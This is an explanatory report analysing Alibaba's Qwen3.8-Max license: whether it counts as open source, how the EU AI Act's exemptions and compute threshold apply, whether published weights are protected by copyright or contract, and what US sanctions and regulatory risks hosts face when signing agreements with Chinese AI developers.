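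Reuters called the model open source before its release, and so have some Alibaba announcements. ModelScope, Alibaba Cloud's model-sharing site, presented the download as the first open-source release of a Max-level model, according to Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026). Qwen used the vaguer terms "open release" and "open-model family" in the model card. Moonshot was more exact about Kimi K3, and Willison credited the company with consistently writing "open weight" instead of "open source". Vercel, a US cloud company that lists the Qwen download in its catalog, warns customers that "the license is not unrestricted".

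### The Open Source Definition

The usual test of whether a license is open source is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), a list of ten criteria for software licenses. The Initiative is a US nonprofit that approves licenses, including MIT and Apache 2.0. A license has to meet all ten, and Alibaba's fails at least three.

One criterion is that a license "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons". Under Alibaba's terms, a host with $40 million in revenue can sell access to the model without an agreement, while a host with $60 million needs one to offer the same service. The criterion has no exception for big companies.

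Another criterion forbids restrictions on using a program "in a specific field of endeavor", and the Initiative gives business use as an example. Selling model access and making AI work assistants are both such fields. The criterion protects everyone who wants to work in a field, so the license fails it even though, as Alibaba could point out, smaller companies can still enter both.

The Initiative also requires that everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights "without the need for execution of an additional license". Alibaba's separate agreement with a large host is an additional license, so the model's license fails this requirement whatever terms the two sides negotiate, even if Alibaba charges nothing.

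The license less clearly breaks the ban on royalties. That ban protects people who sell copies of a program as part of a larger software collection, whereas a host sells the model's output.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Initiative wrote those criteria for programs, which people change by editing source code, but nobody edits a model with 2.4 trillion weights by hand. So in October 2024 the Initiative published a separate Open Source AI Definition, under which anyone must be able to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer has to release the weights and the code for training and running the system. It must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but it need not release all the data.

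Qwen3.8-Max fails the permission requirement for the same reason as before. It also fails the information requirement, because its model card gives the number of layers, the number of experts and instructions for running the model, but doesn't describe the training data or explain how to repeat the training. Switching to the MIT license would fix the permission problem but wouldn't supply the missing information. Most models with permissive licenses fail this definition too, because their developers keep the details of their training data private.

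### Should people use the term more loosely?

That strictness is a good argument for using the term more loosely, because a term that applies only to a few research models is of little use to someone choosing a model for work. A student, a consultancy or a small host can run Qwen3.8-Max, change it and sell the result. For them, Alibaba's license differs very little from the MIT license, while a model they can reach only through an API is a different kind of product. Chinese announcements also commonly use 开源, the ordinary Chinese term for open source, for any public release of weights, so "open source" is a correct translation.

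Users on Moonshot's Hugging Face discussion page disagree about the restrictions. One complained that Kimi K3 was not even open weight, only a "licensable model", which goes too far, since anyone can download it. Another replied that K3 is free for personal use and was expensive to build, so it is natural to protect it from very large companies.

The argument against the looser use of "open source" is that people take the term to mean they already have permission. Many companies let their programmers use software under an approved license without asking a lawyer each time. A programmer at a cloud company who relied on the label could put Qwen3.8-Max into a commercial service and find out later that the company needed an agreement.

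The case against calling Qwen3.8-Max open source is stronger, mainly because people who use that term loosely can say "open weight" instead. That term distinguishes the model from closed ones without implying that every company can use it freely.

### What the EU exempts

Whether the model is open source has legal consequences under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It also covers providers outside the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

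The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret these rules to mean that a developer who uploads a model to a public site for download in the EU has placed it on the EU market, and that the developer, not the site, is the provider. Alibaba is therefore the provider of the downloadable Qwen model. It might have avoided this by clearly excluding the EU, but the reported license has no geographic restrictions.

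| Duty | Open-source model that qualifies for the exemption | Other general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
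| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission about the model | No | No | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack | No | No | Yes |

Article 53(2) removes the two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) removes the duty to appoint a representative. Article 53(2) applies only if the model has a free and open-source license that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution", as the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

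The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, give the reasoning. Recital 102 treats a model as highly transparent if its developer publishes all this under an open-source license, which makes some paperwork unnecessary. But published weights don't reveal what the developer trained the model on or whether it respected copyright. Recital 104 therefore exempts no developer from the copyright policy or the training summary.

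### Does the Qwen3.8-Max license qualify?

Qwen meets the requirement to publish information, since the weights, architecture and instructions are public, but the license is the obstacle to open-source status. Recital 102 refers to people being able to "freely" use the model, and the Commission takes this to mean that the provider won't use its intellectual property rights to restrict use or charge for it.

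The guidelines allow a license to require attribution, so Alibaba's clause about showing the model's name would probably be acceptable by itself. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists terms that disqualify a license, including limits based on the number of users and mandatory commercial licenses for certain uses. Alibaba's separate agreement is a commercial license that companies above the threshold need for two uses, hosting and AI work assistants. The threshold also resembles a limit on users, although it counts revenue. It would be odd if a developer could avoid the rule against user limits by counting revenue instead.

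Monetization could disqualify the model as well. Recital 103 excludes AI components that a provider offers for a price or otherwise monetizes. One of the Commission's examples is a license that allows free academic use but requires payment for commercial use or for use "over a certain scale". Alibaba has a possible defense, because its license requires an agreement but sets no fee, and the threshold measures the size of the company, not how much it uses the model. That defense would be weak if Alibaba asked hosts for a share of their revenue, as Reuters's sources expected. Even if the defense succeeded, the restrictions on use would disqualify the license.

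Alibaba can sell API access to Qwen3.8-27B and still claim the exemption for the model's Apache-licensed weights, provided the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission lets a provider sell optional services, including a premium version with extra features, as long as people can use the free model without buying them.

*Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) raised the same doubt about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the experimental model whose license has no revenue threshold. The Max license is more generous to small companies, but the exemption depends on the license as a whole, so Alibaba can't claim it only for the customers who use the model freely.

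Alibaba could still challenge the Commission's reading in court. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission's AI Office bases its enforcement on them. Alibaba could argue that Article 53(2) requires only a license that allows use, and that its license does so for nearly everyone. It would then have to explain how a company that must first ask permission can use the model "freely".

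Moonshot would have the same difficulty with Kimi K3. Z.ai has a slightly better argument for GLM-5.3, because the Commission accepts proportionate safety conditions that don't unfairly target particular users. But it would have to explain why only companies with more than $10 billion in revenue need its security review.

### Did training take more than 10^25 operations?

The exemption does not apply to a model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications.

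A common estimate of training computation is:

Operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each active parameter takes part in per training token. About two occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the training software calculates how to adjust the weights. Of Qwen3.8-Max's 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion are active.

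Multiplying 6 by 95 billion gives 570 billion operations per token, so training would reach 10^25 operations at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Qwen's model card doesn't give the number of tokens, but a reasonable assumption is 36 trillion, the number Qwen reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

| Assumed training tokens | Estimated operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 0.57 × 10^25 | No |
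| 17.5 trillion | 1.00 × 10^25 | About equal |
| 20 trillion | 1.14 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 36 trillion | 2.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 50 trillion | 2.85 × 10^25 | Yes |

At 36 trillion tokens, the model is at about twice the threshold. To stay below it, Qwen would have had to use less than half as many tokens as it used for Qwen3, which seems unlikely for a much larger flagship. The formula also leaves out some computation that the Act counts, such as fine-tuning and generating training text that the provider keeps private, which can only raise the total.

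The number of active parameters matters just as much. Internet Info Agency mistakenly gave it as 9.5 billion, a tenth of the figure in the model card. At 36 trillion tokens, that error lowers the estimate to 2.05 × 10^24 and makes the model seem well below the threshold.

Passing the threshold creates a presumption, which the provider can contest. Alibaba would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it would, and could argue that the model is not among the most advanced. Its claim that Qwen3.8 is the world's second-best model, reported by Constantin, would not help its case. The duties would apply while the Commission considered the argument. The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in this class if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

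The smaller models, by contrast, would fall below the threshold if they were trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training Flash-Next, which has 6 billion active parameters, would take about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Training Qwen3.8-27B would take about 5.8 × 10^24 if all its parameters are active. Whether each model is exempt would then depend largely on its license. The 27B model would qualify for the exemption, while Flash-Next probably would not.

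### Why a permissive license does not help a high-risk model

The exemption is based on transparency, but a transparent model can still be dangerous. Published weights let researchers study a model, but they also let an attacker train away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. For this reason, Recital 112 stresses early notification for models that a developer plans to release as open source.

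Providers of these models have to address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). If the compute estimate is right, Alibaba would have had the same duties under the Act if it had released Qwen3.8-Max under the MIT license.

A European host does not take over these duties just by running the weights. A company that fine-tunes the model takes them over only if it changes the model substantially. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. If the model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, that threshold would be about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires.

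### The law in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, but Qwen3.8-Max came out too late to qualify for that deadline. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, the day before Alibaba started selling the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The limit is the higher of the two amounts, which would be $3 billion for a company with $100 billion in turnover.

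The EU had amended the Act a week earlier. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, took effect on July 27 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The delay led some people to think that the whole Act was on hold. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 53. One change lets the AI Office charge up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues.

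The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, twelve days after Alibaba published the weights. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes that the office now expects them to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. Mätzler does not name the companies that received requests. The office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. A European software company could use this channel if it can't get the required information about Qwen3.8-Max from Alibaba.

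## Can Alibaba enforce the terms?

Alibaba could probably enforce a separate agreement that a host has signed. It is much less clear whether Alibaba could enforce the public license against a host that has signed nothing, because courts have not settled whether a developer has any rights in weights it has published.

Alibaba has two main legal routes, copyright and contract. A company infringes copyright if it copies a protected work without permission, so Alibaba would not have to show that the company had agreed to the terms. This claim would work only if copyright protects the weights. Alibaba could also sue for breach of contract, but only against a company that had accepted the terms.

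### Does copyright protect weights?

Copyright protects what people create. Qwen's staff chose the model's design, its training data and the training method, but software set each of the model's 2.4 trillion numbers.

For this reason, Princeton computer scientist Henderson and Stanford law professor Lemley conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that US copyright probably doesn't protect most weights. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an AI for pictures or text to a client instructing an artist, since the machine decides how to carry out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer who selects training data has no more control over the resulting weights. They add that US copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and that weights are in effect a procedure for turning input into output.

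The best argument on the other side is a comparison with ordinary software. A compiled program is also a long string of numbers that people can't read, and copying it is infringement. A host copies all of Qwen's weights exactly. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, while weights aren't a translation of anything a person wrote.

Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* also considers the argument for protection that general control over the training process might be enough to make someone the author. But it treats the objection about function as harder to overcome, because each weight can only be expressed as the number it is. The case against copyright is therefore stronger, although a judge might hesitate to leave such an expensive product unprotected.

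Alibaba may own copyright in some of the other files in the download, such as code its programmers wrote. This would not help Alibaba much, because a host can run the weights with vLLM or another program instead.

If copyright does protect weights, the wording of the license matters too. US courts distinguish conditions on the permission from separate promises, and a company that breaks only a promise has not infringed copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court treated the terms of an open-source software license as enforceable conditions. Moonshot AI grants its permission for Kimi K3 "subject to the following conditions", which should help it argue that its terms are conditions too.

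### Rulings in Europe and China

As of February 2026, no court had recognized copyright in a trained model itself, according to Dreyfus' *how to protect an ai trained model* (2026), an article by a law firm. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide updated in September, calls copyright in weights "doubtful" under EU law and notes that the EU's highest court has not ruled on it. Companies often protect weights as trade secrets, but Alibaba generally can't protect weights it has put online this way.

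The EU also gives database makers a separate 15-year right, which the Wolters Kluwer article argues could cover weights. However, the right rewards investment in collecting or presenting existing material, and training arguably creates new material. A bigger difficulty for Alibaba is that only EU-based companies and individuals can hold the right. Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie* finds that most models would be in the public domain and finds no justification for a new right.

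In November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorized in OpenAI's model parameters were reproductions of the lyrics, so weights can contain protected works. The ruling doesn't appear to help developers enforce their terms, because those works belong to the songwriters. Henderson and Lemley think developers are unlikely to argue that their weights store protected text, since copyright owners use that argument to sue them.

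China has gone furthest in protecting a developer. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, which runs the Chinese version of TikTok, in a dispute over a model that turns selfies into cartoons. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court protected the model's architecture and parameters under unfair competition law, not copyright law.

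Douyin had launched its cartoon effect in June 2020, and a company called Yiruike launched a very similar one seven weeks later. The court considered whether Yiruike could have obtained Douyin's model, how closely the two models' parameters matched and whether Yiruike had evidence of developing its own model. It found direct copying highly probable and held Yiruike's lack of contrary evidence against it. In September 2025 China's Supreme People's Court named the ruling a typical case, a label meant to make other courts decide consistently, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*.

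Under the ruling, Alibaba might have a claim against a Chinese host, such as ByteDance's or Baidu's cloud, without proving copyright. But the facts would be less favorable to Alibaba than they were to Douyin, because Yiruike had no permission to use Douyin's model, while Alibaba invited everyone to download Qwen3.8-Max and let most of them sell access to it. Alibaba would have to persuade the court that a large host acts unfairly by ignoring the license's condition about a separate agreement.

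| | Copyright in weights | Other protection for published weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably none, but untested | Contract, which federal copyright law may override |
| European Union | Doubtful, with no ruling from the highest court | Contract; possibly a database right, for EU-based makers only |
| China | The Beijing court declined to apply copyright law | Contract; unfair competition law |

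### Does downloading a file mean accepting the license?

Most US courts enforce online terms if the website gives people reasonable notice of them, according to Henderson and Lemley. The safest method is to make people click to agree before they download, as Meta does on the official pages for its Llama models. Courts are more skeptical of terms behind a link. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that open-source licenses don't need such a button when they work through copyright, because the license simply gives permission. But a developer who relies on contract needs evidence of acceptance.

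Qwen's model card includes short commands that load the model straight from Hugging Face, so a programmer could use it without opening the license file. A student could reasonably argue that they never saw the terms. That defense would be weak for a large cloud company, whose lawyers would normally check the license before the company sold the model. If the company knew the terms and sold the model anyway, a court could well treat that as acceptance.

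A host that fought a contract claim by denying it had accepted the license would also be denying that it had permission to use the weights. If copyright protects the weights, that would amount to admitting infringement. If it doesn't, the host may never have needed permission.

#### People who get the weights from someone else

A contract binds only the parties to it. The Community License and Kimi K3's license both require anyone who passes on a copy to include the notice, but Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. A company that downloaded such a copy in good faith could argue that it never agreed to Alibaba's terms. Alibaba might still have a claim against the person who removed the notice, but that person may have little money.

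Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found an explicit license for 425 of them, or 85 percent. Someone who downloaded one of the other 75 would not have found clear terms to accept. (The count shows how often model pages state a license, not how often users obey one.)

#### When copyright law overrides a contract

In the United States, a claim to enforce a valid contract can still fail, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to a private version of copyright. Lawyers call this preemption, and courts disagree about how broadly it applies.

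In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the license on a database that copyright didn't protect, reasoning that a contract binds only those who agree to it. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by the website Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions of song lyrics in breach of its terms of use. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its claim was an attempt to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. Alibaba's chances could therefore depend on where in the United States it sued.

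Henderson and Lemley note that a promise to pay usually survives preemption, even in courts that are otherwise strict. This is of limited use to Alibaba because the Qwen3.8-Max License is not reported to contain such a promise, only a duty to make a separate agreement. Alibaba could argue that this duty amounts to a price for commercial use, but a judge might see only a ban on copying without Alibaba's consent. The missing price would also make damages hard to calculate, since the host could say that the two sides might have agreed on 5 percent, or on nothing.

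A signed agreement solves most of these problems, because it proves acceptance and sets out what the host must pay. It also avoids an objection that a California judge raised in 2024, when the social network X sued Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts from its site. The judge threw out X's claims over the copying because X was imposing standard terms on hundreds of millions of users. But the judge said that the ruling did not concern "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", which describes a deal between Alibaba and a cloud company well.

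The clause on AI work assistants carries an extra risk for Alibaba. US courts are wary of licenses that stop people from competing, and one appeals court refused to enforce a software copyright because the license barred customers from making rival products for 99 years. Alibaba's clause doesn't ban rivals to Qoder, but it would look more like a ban if Alibaba refused every large coding assistant company that asked for an agreement.

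### Which law and which court?

One version of Alibaba's older licenses, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, took effect when someone accepted it or accessed the model. Alibaba could end the license after a breach, and the user then had to delete the model and stop using it. Alibaba's earlier terms, as posted on Hugging Face, were governed by Chinese law and gave the courts of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, exclusive jurisdiction.

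Moonshot's Kimi K3 license doesn't specify a governing law, a court, a procedure for termination or a right to inspect a host's accounts. The reports of the Qwen3.8-Max License don't mention such clauses either. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* compares the license to MIT, which has none of them, but the Qwen license could still contain them.

If the license names no court, Alibaba could sue a US host where the host does business, and the judge would first have to decide which country's contract law applied. Suing there would spare Alibaba from having to get a Hangzhou judgment enforced abroad, but the host could then raise the American arguments about preemption. A separate agreement can settle all these points in advance.

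### Could Alibaba detect a breach?

Most hosts of Qwen3.8-Max are easy to find because they have to advertise the model to attract customers, but a company that builds it into a product under its own brand is much harder to find.

#### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, a US company that makes a coding assistant, launched its Composer 2 model on March 19, 2026. It presented Composer 2 as its own and did not name the model it was built on. After users asked, Cursor acknowledged that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

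The evidence doesn't establish that the episode was a license violation, though people sometimes cite it as one. The next day, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that it used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Moonshot had not yet introduced its clause about hosts. Its earlier attribution clause might have applied to a product as popular as Cursor, but the partnership could have set different terms. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version of Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5.

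The episode shows that a well-known company can sell a product without telling customers whose model it uses. In this case the truth came out within about a day, but a less popular product would attract far less scrutiny.

#### Testing a service from outside

Alibaba can send questions to a service it suspects and compare the answers with those of its own model. Suppose Qwen3.8-Max answers "yes" to a certain question 70 times in 100 on average, and another model does so 40 times. Chance would usually shift either count by only about five. A few dozen well-chosen questions would distinguish the two models quite reliably.

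The test becomes less reliable if the service adds hidden instructions, compresses the weights or trains the model further, because each of these changes the answers. Chae and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor or detect what others do with the models.

#### Fine-tuned versions

Comparing the models' weights gives better evidence. Fine-tuning usually keeps a model's architecture and changes most of its weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3.8-Max would still have 92 layers and 512 experts, with very similar weights. But a company that sells only access keeps its weights private. Alibaba would probably need a court order to see them, and it would need some outside evidence to get one. The Beijing court's approach would help Alibaba, because Yiruike lost partly for failing to produce evidence that its model was different.

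#### Models trained on Qwen's answers

A company can also use Qwen3.8-Max to write millions of answers and train a different model on them, a method called distillation. The new model may behave much like Qwen without containing any of its weights. Someone who tested only its answers could mistake it for a copy, but comparing the weights would show no match.

Copyright is unlikely to cover a model trained on Qwen's answers. Henderson and Lemley argue that developers own no copyright in their models' output, and that the Genius ruling involved almost the same situation as distillation. A company that trains on answers published by someone else has no contract with Alibaba.

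Alibaba has a slightly better argument against a large host that runs Qwen3.8-Max itself to produce the training text. The internal-use exemptions from Moonshot and in Alibaba's Community License don't cover making the model's "underlying capabilities" available to outsiders, and selling access to a distilled model might count as that. But Alibaba would have to prove where the training text came from, and Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose the sources of such text in a standard way.

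#### A private company's revenue

Alibaba must also show that the company is above the threshold, which is hard if the company doesn't publish its accounts. An outsider might estimate a private host's revenue at $35 million to $70 million, which is too wide a range to show whether the host needs an agreement. Affiliates make the estimate harder, because Alibaba would have to know which companies belong to the group and what each earned in the same 12 months.

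Without a right to audit, Alibaba can only ask the host for its figures, and the host may refuse. Alibaba could demand the host's accounts in a US lawsuit, but the suit would be expensive and the accounts might show revenue of $48 million.

### Why would a large host sign?

AI developers have rarely tried to enforce their licenses. In 2023 Meta sent copyright notices to get unofficial copies of its Llama model taken down, but it gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. A host might reasonably conclude that it could ignore Alibaba's license.

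For a large host, that would be a poor bet unless signing was expensive. The host from the earlier example has $3.2 million in yearly sales of Qwen3.8-Max, so a 10 percent revenue share would cost it $320,000 a year. If a lawsuit would cost the host $3 million that it could never recover, signing is cheaper as long as the chance of being sued that year is above about 11 percent. At a 30 percent share, or $960,000, the chance would have to be above 32 percent. This calculation leaves out what the host would owe if it lost, and the customers it would disappoint if a judge ordered it to stop selling the model.

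A 10 percent share would cost a host with ten times the sales $3.2 million a year. That is more than the assumed cost of the lawsuit, so the host would have more reason to fight. Alibaba would also have more reason to sue. The likely result is a lower percentage, and the legal doubts give the host a good argument for one.

Large hosts have other reasons to sign. Business customers often want a supplier to promise that it has the rights to what it sells, and a host without an agreement would take a risk by making that promise. A cloud company operating in China could face an unfair competition claim there. A host may also want help with deployment, early access to new models or permission to sell Qwen4-Max, whose weights it can't download. DigitalOcean made its agreement with Moonshot despite the same doubts about copyright in weights.

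Alibaba has its own reasons to avoid a trial. A US court ruling that nobody owns published weights would weaken its position with every other host in the country. A lawsuit could also draw attention to how Alibaba gathered its training data. Henderson and Lemley think this risk makes developers reluctant to sue, because many of them copied material from websites whose terms prohibited it. Both sides can avoid a ruling by negotiating a percentage privately.

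## What does an agreement with a Chinese developer mean for US companies?

A US host that signs an agreement with Alibaba or Moonshot is easier for the US government to regulate, because it is plainly doing business with a Chinese company. A host that only downloads public weights might escape some of the same rules. By early December 2026, the government had restricted what some federal agencies could use but was still debating what to do about private companies.

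### From downloading a file to doing business

Interconnected made this argument on the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Until then, a US host could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without an explicit deal with Moonshot. The blog cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official who specializes in export and transaction controls. He argues that courts might not let the government prohibit this practice, because a download could count as an exempt transfer of "information" rather than a controlled service.

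Harrell supports some regulation. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Harrell (2025) called for a more comprehensive framework to address the risks of Chinese software and cross-border data flows.

The exemption comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions. The act lets the president restrict dealings with foreign companies during a declared emergency, but not trade in "informational materials". According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the exemption covers materials that already exist and is connected to the First Amendment. In 2020 federal judges relied on the exemption to block the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

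Kimi K3's weights have been published, but the next model's do not exist yet. Even if weights count as information, the exemption might not cover the early access and deployment help that hosts pay for.

### Which rules could apply?

The Commerce Department's information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rule lets it block transactions that threaten national security and involve technology from a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China. Commerce used the rule in 2024 to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, though Interconnected calls the rule little used.

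The executive order behind the rule covers a transaction only if a foreign country or company has an interest in it, and it expressly includes "an interest in a contract". A host that owes Moonshot 20 percent of its Kimi K3 sales has clearly given Moonshot such an interest. If a company downloads the weights for free, the government would have to rely on whatever rights Moonshot keeps in published weights, and those rights are doubtful.

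A full sanctions listing by the Treasury Department goes further, because Americans generally can't pay a listed company or carry out a contract with it without the Treasury's permission. A host would have to stop paying the developer and freeze any money it already owed.

The Commerce Department's Entity List, often mentioned together with sanctions, mainly restricts what companies send to a listed company, not what they buy from it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the proposal to put export controls on imports "puzzling". Z.ai is on the list under its other name, Zhipu, but Hugging Face still used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 this summer to analyze a break-in by OpenAI's models.

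A listed developer could therefore still collect a revenue share, but a host might need an export license to send it technical information. For GLM-5.3, the largest clouds might need such a license to give Z.ai the information it wants for its security review.

A Justice Department rule also restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as health records. A host can run downloaded weights without sending any data to the developer. But data access was one of the unsettled issues in Moonshot's talks with the big clouds, so a host would need to word any audit clause carefully.

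| Rule | Host that only downloads weights | Host with a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ICTS rule | Uncertain | Much more clearly covered |
| Treasury sanctions on the developer | Uncertain; the information exemption may apply | Must stop paying unless the Treasury permits it |
| Entity List | Little direct effect | Can generally pay, but may need a license to send technology |
| Justice Department data rule | No effect if the developer receives no data | Depends on what data the developer can see |

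### How much difference does the contract make?

Interconnected is right that a contract makes regulation easier, but simply downloading the weights may not be much safer. The ICTS rule covers installing and using technology as well as buying it. The government could also argue that weights don't count as information under the sanctions exemption. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights work mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people also use source code to express ideas to each other. That article is about free speech, but a court could apply similar reasoning to the exemption.

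A host would want to defeat a copyright claim by arguing that weights are just a procedure for turning input into output. That conflicts with the argument it would want to make against a sanctions claim, which is that weights are more like a book.

Congress could also remove the doubt by passing a law, since the exemption limits only the president's powers under IEEPA. It passed one covering TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

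Sanctions on Moonshot would bar a host above the revenue threshold from making the agreement it needs, while a smaller host could try to rely on the information exemption.

An agreement for Qwen3.8-Max adds less risk for a host that already rents machines from Alibaba Cloud, perhaps to serve customers in Asia. If the Treasury listed Alibaba, the host would have to stop renting them whether or not it had signed the agreement. If it had signed, it would also lose the model. The agreement does add some risk under the ICTS rule, because Commerce could block it and leave the cloud rental alone.

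An agreement with Moonshot would add more risk for this host than one with Alibaba, because it would be a new relationship. Sanctions on Alibaba would not automatically extend to Moonshot because of Alibaba's investment in it. The Treasury automatically extends sanctions only to companies that are at least 50 percent owned by sanctioned owners.

The risk of a ban also affects how a host should pay Alibaba. The host in the earlier example makes $1.28 million in gross profit a year before paying Alibaba. Suppose it spends $200,000 on lawyers and setup, and a ban stops its sales after two months.

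| | 20% revenue share | Fixed fee of $640,000, paid in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit in two months, before paying Alibaba | $213,000 | $213,000 |
| Payment to Alibaba | $107,000 | $640,000 |
| Lawyers and setup | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss | $93,000 | $627,000 |

The two arrangements cost the same over a full year. A host that fears a ban should prefer the revenue share, or at least insist on a refund.

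### Is Alibaba or Moonshot on a US list?

Neither Alibaba nor Moonshot appears to be under full Treasury sanctions. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were negotiating with Moonshot in August, which full sanctions would have prevented. In November, officials were still looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models, including Alibaba's, without imposing new restrictions.

A place on the Entity List is harder to rule out this way, because the list doesn't prevent such talks. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Commerce considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the list in 2025, but officials who feared stifling innovation stopped the plan. The foreword to the November House report describes Zhipu as a company on the Entity List, but doesn't describe Alibaba or Moonshot that way.

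The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it considers linked to China's military. In February 2026 it posted a version that included Alibaba, then withdrew it the same day. The list doesn't forbid private contracts, but it limits what the Pentagon can buy, so a host with defense customers should check the current version before signing.

### The accusation against Moonshot

The most likely reason for listing Moonshot is the White House's accusation that it copied American technology. Lawfare reported that in July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of running a platform for large-scale distillation of US models. Officials alleged that it had trained Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5. Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026) reports that on July 22 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened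 to sanction Chinese companies or put them on the Entity List for distillation that amounted to theft.

Moonshot denies distilling Kimi K3 from other models, and Chinese officials have called the accusation unfounded. Just Security considers the claim about Fable 5 weak and quotes AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks that, given the timing, Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3.

That objection doesn't address the broader accusation of copying from US models. On September 8, three US security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the House report.

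A host can't wait for a court to settle the question, because the Treasury can list a company without a trial. Just Security argues that a US company with a complaint should instead go to the International Trade Commission, which investigates unfair imports and can block products that infringe. Amazon and Google have another reason for caution because they have invested in Anthropic and would be paying the company accused of copying it.

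### The House report and other measures

On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The chairmen present the new licenses as a sign that Chinese models may become expensive once US companies depend on them.

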